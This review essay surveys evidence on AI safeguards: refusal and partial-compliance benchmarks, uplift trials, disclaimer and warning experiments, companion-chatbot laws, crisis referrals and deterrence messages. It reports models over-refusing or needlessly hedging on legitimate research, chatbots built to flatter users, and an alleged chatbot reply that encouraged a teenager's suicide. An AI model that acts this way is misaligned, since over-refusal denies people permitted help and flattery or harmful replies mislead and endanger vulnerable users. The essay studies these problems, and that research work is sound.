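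GPT-5 scored highly on both refusals and safe completions, although it refused 66.8% of the hardest prompts. This is probably because the two measures overlap. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found refusals by searching for typical phrases, so an answer that began by declining and went on to give useful advice could count as both.

*RefusalBench* distinguishes full answers from partial compliance, which it defines as addressing the task but leaving out substantial parts, with explicit hedging or caveats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partially complied with 64.3% of dual-use biology prompts. DeepSeek R1 partially complied with 36.2%, answered 59.1% in full and refused none.

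Much of this hedging may have little to do with safety. Among the nine models that often gave partial answers, only 32.4% of the partial answers to dual-use prompts cited a safety policy, a biosecurity concern or possible misuse. Across all models, partial and redirected answers were more common for benign prompts (18.0%) than for dual-use ones (13.5%). A model may leave something out because it is unsure or lacks information, and then there is no reason to expect the missing part to be the dangerous one.

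*RefusalBench* also counts answers to a modified or narrower task as indirect refusals and includes them in its main refusal rate. The type of answer that did best in OpenSafeIntent therefore appears unhelpful in *RefusalBench*, but successful in Health-ORSC-Bench if it answers enough of the question.

Some new benchmarks do not measure partial answers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks and recorded only whether each agent accepted or refused. Some tasks hid the danger in an attached file, such as one containing a toxin's sequence. Most agents refused legitimate research more often than they refused the tasks with hidden dangers. If a model never opened the file, it would not know what to withhold, so a general answer would be no safer.

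### What trials with people could add

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people, instead of relying on a grader's opinion. Researchers give people a difficult task, allow only some of them to use the model, and compare how well each group does. Such trials could show whether a general answer gives people what they were missing, but those published so far were designed to answer a broader question.

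*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but that figure would include anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it. The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, but they did not assign participants to receive one or the other.

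In a virology design task, the researchers gave everyone the published paper that described the method, and the group with AI did no better than the group without it (0.53 against 0.58). They think this is because participants no longer had to find the paper. If so, a model could have supplied much of the help by naming the right paper, without giving any steps. Some refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected this task, so the result is only suggestive.

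Practical work may be different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where much of the skill is hard to put into words. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reviews such studies, reports that the trial involved 153 novices and found no significant uplift on its main measure, with modest benefits at intermediate stages. If full answers from mid-2025 models added little to laboratory work, restricting them would have prevented little there, though more capable models could change that.

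The study in that review closest to a comparison of safeguards is a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts in three groups. It used both a safety-trained version of Claude 3 and one trained only to be helpful, and found no significant uplift. Even a clear difference between the two versions would not have shown whether restricted answers are safer than refusals, because a safety-trained model gives both.

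No published trial seems to have compared restricted answers with refusals. Researchers could randomly assign people to a model that refuses, one that gives general answers, one that reframes the request or one that answers in full, and give them all a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. The trial would need both experts and beginners, since a general answer may help them by different amounts. Subject experts could also identify beforehand which piece of information people usually lack, then check whether the general answers contained it.

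The number of people required is a serious obstacle. With one pass-or-fail task per person, a trial needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 17%. If general answers raised success only from 5% to 8%, it would need more than 1,000 in each group. Giving each person several tasks would reduce that number, but a small trial that found no difference would still be poor evidence that general answers are safe.

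## Do warnings make people check AI advice?

Warnings are easier to test than restricted answers because the test advice can be harmless. Researchers give everyone the same advice, warn only some participants, and compare what the groups do. In most of these experiments, some or all of the advice is wrong, misleading or flattering. A warning succeeds if it makes people follow less of that advice without making them distrust good advice too.

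### The steps between a warning and a different decision

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her painful red eye will clear up on its own, and a notice under the chat box says that the chatbot can make mistakes. The notice helps her only if she sees it, understands it, believes that this answer could be wrong, and checks it. She then has to find a source that reveals the error and change her plans.

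People can drop out at every step. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people receive the wrong answer: 60 see the notice, 48 understand it, 24 think it could apply to them, 12 check, and 6 find the error. If a brighter notice were seen by all 100 and the later rates stayed the same, only 10 would find the error.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review published in June, separates four outcomes that studies often merge: doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully, and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer but follow it anyway because checking is too much trouble, or may check it against a source that repeats the mistake. Others may reject answers without checking, which protects them when the answers are wrong but also makes them miss good advice.

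Researchers usually measure only the final decision. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear which step failed.

### Disclaimers like those on real chatbots

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer against two more elaborate interventions. 400 people recruited online answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

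One group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it because the model might not know their full situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain about. The fourth group saw only reasoning and had to work out the answer it implied. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

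| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they were better at telling the two apart. Highlighting and implied answers most reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people also seemed to accept less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly.

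This is some of the best evidence for an ordinary disclaimer, but it is weak. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times, testing each of three interventions once on the logic questions and three times on the bean estimates, which they scored in three ways. One comparison was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, so a difference at least that large would appear about 4% of the time if the disclaimer did nothing. Among 12 comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

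The bean estimates gave little support. People who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the advice in general. The share who almost completely adopted bad advice fell from 32% to 21%. The share who did the same with good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, but not significantly. None of the interventions significantly improved the final answers on either task. On the logic questions, participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after advice. They could have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

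Participants could also do little to verify the advice, as the disclaimer asked, because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources. They could only reread the question and think again. The disclaimer added the least time of the three interventions. If it really helped, it probably did so by making people a little more doubtful. The experiment cannot show whether it would lead anyone to check an outside source.

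A preregistered German experiment from October 2023 measured trust instead of decisions. The researchers asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation in which a fictional chatbot discussed the risks. Half also saw a disclaimer that the sources of the chatbot's data were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. People who saw it rated the chatbot slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Ratings depended far more on what people already thought of chatbots.

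A later question checked whether participants remembered being told about the chatbot's data sources, and 55% got it wrong. Many had evidently paid little attention to this detail, but the disclaimer still had no significant effect when the researchers excluded those who answered wrongly. The conversation was factually correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement. For the same reason, the experiment could not show whether a disclaimer helps people catch an error.

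In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (July 2026) surveyed 115 people about wrong medical advice. They showed them 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever, and asked whether they would seek a second opinion. The share who said they would ranged from 50% to 89% for the seven answers with a disclaimer, and varied about as widely for the eight without one.

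The study's design cannot isolate the effect of a disclaimer. The answer that made the most participants want a second opinion included a disclaimer, but it also said that heartburn is never dangerous, so someone with recurring heartburn should ignore it. Only 11% of participants thought that advice was accurate, and their doubt explains their caution at least as well as the disclaimer does. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, everyone saw the answers in the same order, and the study measured only what participants said they would do.

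The survey does show how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones without help. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong answers about two points less than the right ones. But between 11% and 36% of them believed each of the five wrong answers. The most convincing was that eye strain or dehydration had caused a headache with visual disturbance. A warning would have to work on the minority who see nothing wrong with the answer itself.

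### Doubting the source but believing the message

A warning may lower people's trust without changing their decisions. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found this in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which compared a bare disclaimer with an explanation of why AI misleads people. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article that ChatGPT had helped to write. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers then asked participants how much they agreed with claims like those in the article and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

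In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's notice after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice had no significant effect on their trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. Another group read the article after a 174-word explanation of how AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and sometimes produce false claims. The explanation lowered their trust in AI, but they agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who received no warning.

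The second experiment used a longer explanation, with examples such as invented experts and statistics. After the article, some participants also saw a correction, which said that fact-checkers had found parts of the article misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced agreement with the claims, but the explanation alone again did not. People who received both agreed about as much as a comparison group who had never seen the misleading arguments.

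Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the explanation doubted the article but did not know enough economics to find its flaws. The correction in effect did the checking for its readers. That account is plausible, but the difference between the explanation's effect (0.25 standard deviations) and the correction's (0.36) was not significant, and the explanation may have had a small benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm.

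Flattery gives people another reason to keep a belief after they have learned to distrust its source. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third saw the same warning with an added statement that this can harm relationships and well-being. A fourth saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, which had no measurable effect.

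The table shows the effects of the two warnings about flattery as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the group without a label divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 (significant) | −0.16 (significant) |
| How objective the chatbot seemed | −0.11 (significant) | −0.11 (significant) |
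| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 (significant) | −0.11 (significant) |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. The researchers worry that such labels give a false sense of protection.

The banner's estimated effect on feeling in the right (−0.09) is close to its effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11), although only the second is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, but their data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right. The experiment therefore does not rule out a small benefit, but it makes a large one very unlikely, even with a banner that described the exact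 problem and stayed on the screen.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and neither warning changed that feeling. Readers may also accept that chatbots flatter other people but doubt that it is happening to them. The warning would then fail at the third step, where readers have to believe it applies to them. A label could even backfire by convincing people that they now understand the system and can safely rely on it.

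### Warnings that reduced errors

The best results for warnings come from three experiments by Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants played doctors deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, an AI system recommended a diagnosis. It was right on 50 of them and always wrong when the colours were split 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

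In the first experiment, some participants learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Others learned that 80% were correct, the same fact in a more reassuring form. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The table shows how often people who still had the AI's advice misclassified the samples it got wrong.

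| Experiment | Warning | Errors with the warning | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 (same students) | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, the group that knew about the AI's 20% error rate made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Results did not differ significantly between the error-rate and accuracy-rate framings, though Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate. The warnings did not make people less accurate on the samples where the AI was right, so they do not seem to have made people distrust the AI in general.

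The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but did not clearly help in the third, which used the same message and nearly the same procedure. Nothing obvious explains the difference, and chance may have exaggerated the effect in the second experiment or hidden one in the third. A simple average across both experiments gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. People in the third experiment who worked without AI had an error rate of 4%, so in these samples removing the AI's advice would have prevented many more errors than warning people about it.

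Some of a warning's benefit may come after people stop using the AI. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples once its advice stopped, compared with 15% for those who had seen the warning and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI advice. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is indirect evidence that a warning stops people from learning an AI's bias.

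Two things probably made the warnings more effective. The warnings appeared on a separate screen before the task, so people were likely to see them. People could also check the advice easily, because the correct diagnosis was visible in the picture. Someone who asks about a drug interaction cannot check the answer just by looking at it more carefully.

Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to keep participants from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the uninformed group later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet it followed the wrong advice most often. Its errors increased partway through the assisted phase, while the group that had been told the error rate was 20% stayed cautious. An early warning may have helped by making people cautious before they got into the habit of agreeing.

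### What makes a warning worth acting on

Much of this pattern makes sense if people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × q × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the time or effort a check takes. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, acting on a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes, and a check takes three minutes. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so it is reasonable not to check.

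A general disclaimer doesn't change any of these quantities. It can only remind people of *p*, and people who already have a fair idea of it have little reason to act differently. A warning that identifies a kind of question the model gets wrong 20% of the time raises the expected benefit of checking to 10 minutes. A link to a good source can cut the time needed to check to one minute, which makes checking worthwhile even at the original error rate.

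Few people make this calculation, but it fits several of the results. In the tissue task, *q* was close to 1 and *c* was close to zero, so a little extra doubt was enough to make people check. For readers of the economics article, *q* was low until the researchers supplied the criticisms. In the flattery experiment, nobody could look up who was right in a private quarrel, and people may not have wanted to find out.

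Drawing on a wider set of studies, Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude that general warnings are easy for organisations to deploy but have the "weakest and most mixed effects". In one experiment they cover, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, across three kinds of task, people who read descriptions of where a particular AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Links to sources also seemed to help people resist wrong answers, but people sometimes relied on a model more when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

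The evidence that specific warnings work better is limited. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the advice, so nobody knows whether the same warning works better on medical doses than on travel plans. The warning about flattery was fairly specific but had little effect.

Timing does not explain the results well either. The warnings in the tissue experiments came first and mostly worked. The explanation of AI's faults also came first, but it did not significantly change what readers believed about economics. The correction that worked came after the article, and its advantage was probably that it identified the article as misleading and gave reasons.

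If specificity matters, a caveat such as "this dose is too high for a child" should help more than "I am not a doctor", because the reader learns what to check or no longer needs to check at all. But a model can give that caveat only if it recognises the danger, and in Knebel and colleagues' tests on eye problems, disclaimers had almost no tendency to appear where the advice was harmful. A general disclaimer at least applies to mistakes that the model does not recognise.

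### What users do in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026), Biswas and Lin examined how users replied to chatbots in 98,007 real conversations, rather than in experiments with assigned tasks. The data contain 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's reply. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

Users questioned 28.7% of these answers. They either checked the answer, for example by asking for a source or writing "Are you sure?", or challenged it by disputing it or proposing a correction. After the other answers, they carried on without visible doubt.

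Disclaimers and suggestions to verify were both more common before users checked or challenged the AI's answer than before they accepted it. After a suggestion to verify, the probability of checking, relative to accepting, was 23% higher, and that of challenging was 24% higher. Expressions of uncertainty were the only feature significantly more associated with checking than with challenging. This difference was slight overall but larger in conversations about technical help.

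These associations do not show that disclaimers made people check. Chatbots may add disclaimers when an answer is shaky or the subject is sensitive, and users might have questioned those answers anyway. Biswas and Lin also could not see whether users checked other sources. Someone who read the disclaimer, opened a medical website and returned satisfied would count as having accepted the answer, so 28.7% may understate how much people checked.

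A statistical model that used only features of an answer's wording, such as disclaimers, links and uncertain language, predicted the user's next reply barely better than guessing (AUC 0.55). The subject and purpose of the conversation, together with the reply's position in it, predicted it slightly better (0.59). Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. A warning may therefore have to change how a user approaches the whole conversation, which one sentence is unlikely to do.

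Even users who wanted to check an answer often had little to check it against. Only 1.33% of the relevant answers contained a web address. Language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority appeared in 31.9%, though a small manual check suggests that about a third of those matches were mistaken. Users who asked the chatbot whether it was sure were relying on the same system that might have made the mistake.

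### Whether people get used to warnings

Most of these experiments lasted about 15 minutes or less, and participants saw a warning once or a few times. A regular chatbot user may see the same warning thousands of times. Bo and colleagues, like Doherty and colleagues, warn that people may learn to ignore routine disclaimers, an effect known as alarm fatigue, but neither team tested this.

A constant warning is likely to become easier to ignore as models improve. If 5% of answers are wrong, a user who checks every answer finds no error 19 times out of 20, and at an error rate of 1%, 99 times out of 100. Users may therefore be least prepared for the few serious mistakes that remain.

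Doctors accept fewer recommendations from advisory software when it makes many, according to research described in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). The comparison with AI disclaimers is only suggestive, because those recommendations interrupt doctors' work and call for a response, while a line under a chat box does neither. People may stop noticing the line without ever deciding to ignore it.

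The tissue experiments offer a little evidence on the other side. In the first, people who read about the 20% error rate once, at the start, stayed cautious through all 60 assisted samples. A single prominent warning may stay effective longer than a repeated one that people stop noticing, but an experiment of less than an hour cannot show what happens over months.

Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, such as students who sometimes consult a tutoring chatbot. They also propose working the disclaimer into the conversation in less predictable ways, or showing it only where errors are especially common. Less predictable wording might keep people's attention, but only targeting error-prone topics would also make the warning more informative. A developer could test habituation properly by showing different notices to random groups of users for several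 months, inserting harmless errors, and comparing how many each group caught at the beginning and at the end.

### Withholding some answers instead

An AI that is unsure could give no answer instead of an answer with a warning. With this selective abstention, users get no advice on some questions, and they may also treat the advice they do get differently.

In October 2026, Wolczynski and colleagues reported an experiment on this second effect. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input to be useful, and on two of the eight decisions it displayed "No advice available." They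 compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| Participants | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Considered themselves experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI withheld advice on a few decisions, acceptance of its advice rose by 15.1 percentage points among people who considered themselves experts. Acceptance fell by 5.3 points among the others. That fall was not significant in the main analysis, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. They argue that having fewer comparisons to make left the self-described experts more open to later advice.

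The comparison may overstate the benefit of withholding advice. When the AI gave one group no advice, it recommended an equally good alternative to the other group, so it could suggest a needless change to someone who had already chosen well. Experts in that group may have grown tired of pointless disagreement, in which case improving the advice might have helped as much as withholding it.

The AI's recommendations were also always sound, so higher acceptance was a good result. If some had been wrong, the experts' greater openness could have led them to rely on the AI too much. The experts had been told that the AI gave advice only when it had something useful to add, which is close to the opposite of a disclaimer.

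Much of the benefit would come from withholding mainly wrong answers, which doesn't require users to notice a warning, understand it or look anything up. As an invented example, suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and users follow 80% of the answers, whether right or wrong. They follow 16 wrong answers and 64 right ones. If the AI instead withholds 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, users follow 4 wrong answers and 56 right ones. Even if they then followed every remaining answer, they would follow only 5 wrong ones.

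This depends on the AI's ability to identify its own likely mistakes, as does a well-placed warning. An AI that withheld 25 answers at random would give users less help and leave the remaining answers just as unreliable. Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random which advice to withhold so that they could separate people's reactions from any improvement in the advice. Their experiment therefore does not show whether users of a selective AI would catch the mistakes it still makes, or whether they would check its answers less because it withholds others.

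## Warnings to people in distress and to people with harmful aims

Warnings about AI errors are meant for readers who want a correct answer and may not realise that the one they have is wrong. Other warnings go to people who have no such mistake to correct. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night usually knows that it is a machine, and a warning helps them only if it changes how they feel or where they turn for support. People who search for illegal images know what they are looking for, so a warning stops them only if it makes them give up something they want.

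### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California require companies to remind some users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a person. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis of the state's newest chatbot law, says this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, because it depends on what a system can do. The table shows the rules on reminders as of December 2026.

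| Law | Who must receive the reminder | How often | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours as it continues | Now |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows are under 18 | At least every three hours | Until the end of 2026 |
| California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law | Users under 18, or all users if the company does not determine their ages | "Periodically" during long conversations | From 1 July 2027 |

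The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the reminder to state only that the user is not communicating with a human. California's reminder also suggests a break, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). A July 2025 draft of the California bill would have covered users of all ages, according to an official analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). Under the final version, adults get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

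Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties begin six months later. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three-hour reminder with no apparent delay, so California may have no periodic reminder for minors in the first half of 2027. The new duties include default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours a day, so a child would not reach a three-hour reminder unless a parent changed those limits.

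In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), New York state assembly member Alex Bores said that users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human and develop feelings for it. He said a reminder "interrupts that process".

### Whether reminders could make things worse

In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. They based their argument on earlier research, not a new experiment.

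They point out that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it is not human and become attached to it anyway. Many confide in it because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip about them. Since confiding tends to strengthen attachment, a reminder that the chatbot is not human could encourage the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also hurt them. Some users get real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial. Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that a reminder may leave an isolated person "feeling even more alone". The two researchers fear that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less harm in less emotional conversations.

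The first point is well supported, but studies of attached users leave out people who didn't become attached because they knew they were talking to an AI. Bores also accepts that users know this, and his argument depends on the reminder interrupting them. If the interruption is what helps, suggesting a break might work just as well without the painful reminder that the chatbot isn't human. SB 243 puts both in one notice, so even a clear benefit would not show which part was responsible.

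Knowing that a chatbot is not human may encourage people to confide in it, but reminding someone who already knows this will not necessarily lead them to confide more.

The wording of a reminder probably also matters. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says New York's reminder must tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Someone who values a chatbot's sympathy would probably find those words more painful than a plain statement that it is not a person. Section 1702 does not include them, so this part of the objection applies less strongly to the law as enacted.

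Two later studies of users support parts of the argument. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who found their conversations emotionally significant even though they knew the AI was artificial. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. The participant was sad about being alone as well as about talking to an AI, and the study did not test whether a reminder that the chatbot was an AI would have made the sadness worse.

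No experiment seems to have tested reminders on people who are attached to a chatbot or in distress. The closest result comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on flattery, in which a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. But those participants discussed one personal conflict, and many may not have been lonely or attached. A better test would randomly give regular users of companion chatbots a plain reminder, a suggestion to take a break or no notice. It would then track their distress, chatbot use and contact with other people for several weeks.

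Laestadius also wants to know when companies should protect users by pausing reminders. New York's rule has no exception for someone in crisis, so a company that skipped a reminder for that reason could break the law. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

A three-hour rule also misses many heavy users. Someone in New York who talks to an AI companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night sees only one reminder a day, at the start of the conversation.

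### From reminders to limits on what the chatbot says

Both states have begun to restrict what companion chatbots may say to minors. New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits 12 kinds of feature. For example, a chatbot may not flatter a minor or suggest to them that it is alive or feels human emotions. The restrictions also apply to adults until the company has checked their age. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck describes this as a move beyond basic disclosures to regulating chatbot design.

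Such limits don't depend on a young user noticing a reminder or acting on it. They also stop the chatbot from professing affection, which undermines a notice that it is only software. Verified adults in New York can still receive both messages, because the new law keeps the old reminders but doesn't restrict what the chatbot may say to these users.

Restricting a chatbot's content can also remove useful warnings. New York's law limits how a chatbot uses personal information from earlier sessions. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

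### Crisis referrals while the conversation continues

Both states also require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires reasonable efforts to detect these users and names the 988 crisis line as an example of a service. California also requires companies to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

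A referral does not usually end the conversation. The user can keep writing without calling the number, so the chatbot's next replies may matter more than the referral. California's rule limits what the chatbot says and also requires it to tell the user where to find help.

Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of their son Adam, a California teenager who died in 2025. Evidence that the chatbot also referred him to help could not settle that allegation, because a long conversation can contain many referrals as well as replies that made the danger worse.

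In a case like this, the company could cite the referrals as proof that its product repeatedly directed the user to help. The family could reply that each referral showed that the system had detected the danger and continued anyway. That behaviour would resemble the execution failures that Uppaal and colleagues found on dual-use prompts, where a model had given an unsafe answer even though it could identify the risk when asked. A court would also have to consider whether the replies contributed to the death and what the company should have done once it detected the danger.

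The case has already influenced the law in California, which named Adam's Law after him with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child will have to do more than display a number. It must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child in serious danger, or provide a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line.

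A direct connection removes some of the steps at which a distressed person might give up, such as leaving the conversation and dialling. In the most serious cases, the company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, so investigators could check whether the chatbot gave a referral and read what it wrote afterwards.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many referrals to crisis services they issued, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. These figures will not show whether referrals work, because they don't include how many people contacted a service. The number of referrals could rise because more users are in distress, detection has improved or there are more false alarms.

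False alarms could easily make up most of the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 conversations involve someone at risk. A detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

share of referrals that reach someone at risk = 80 / (80 + 999) = 7.4%

A short message with a phone number does little harm to the other 999 people, so it may be worth sending even at this rate. Alerting a parent by mistake is more serious because it exposes a private conversation and could make a child less willing to ask for help. This is a good reason for the law to reserve alerts for credible and imminent threats.

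A developer could measure the effect of referrals without withholding help from anyone. It could randomly show some users a crisis line's phone number and others a button that connects them directly, then work with the crisis line to count how many people in each group made contact. The developer would also need to check what the chatbot wrote afterwards, since a more effective referral would not make up for a harmful reply.

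### Messages that deter people from illegal material

Online services have shown warnings to people looking for sexual images of children. Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024) describes warnings on search pages and on splash pages, which visitors see before reaching a site, and helpline campaigns run by charities. Researchers have tested the warnings with decoy websites, which appear to offer sexual material, to see who tries to enter.

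Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, randomly assigned 528 people who were trying to visit a decoy website called Swap My Babe to one of three groups. One group went straight to the landing page. The second first saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and the third saw the same warning with an animation.

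| What visitors saw first | Share who tried to enter the site |
|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| Written warning | 43% |
| Written warning with an animation | 38% |

The written warning therefore cut attempts by 17 percentage points, a relative reduction of a little over a quarter. If the groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the percentage-point reduction is roughly 7 to 27 points. The animation's additional 5 points could easily be due to chance.

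An earlier experiment with 419 people, *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022), used a decoy site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, as a stand-in for illegal material. Some visitors went straight to the landing page, while others first saw one of several warnings, including messages that viewing could harm them, that it harmed victims, or that police could track them. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention programmes, considered both experiments and rates such warnings "Effective".

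These experiments recorded what people did at a site they had chosen to visit, which makes them stronger evidence than a survey about intentions. But many visitors may have wanted only legal pornography and turned back when they learned the site might be riskier than they thought. Determined offenders might respond less. Someone who left the decoy could also have gone to a real site. About four in ten visitors tried to enter despite the warning.

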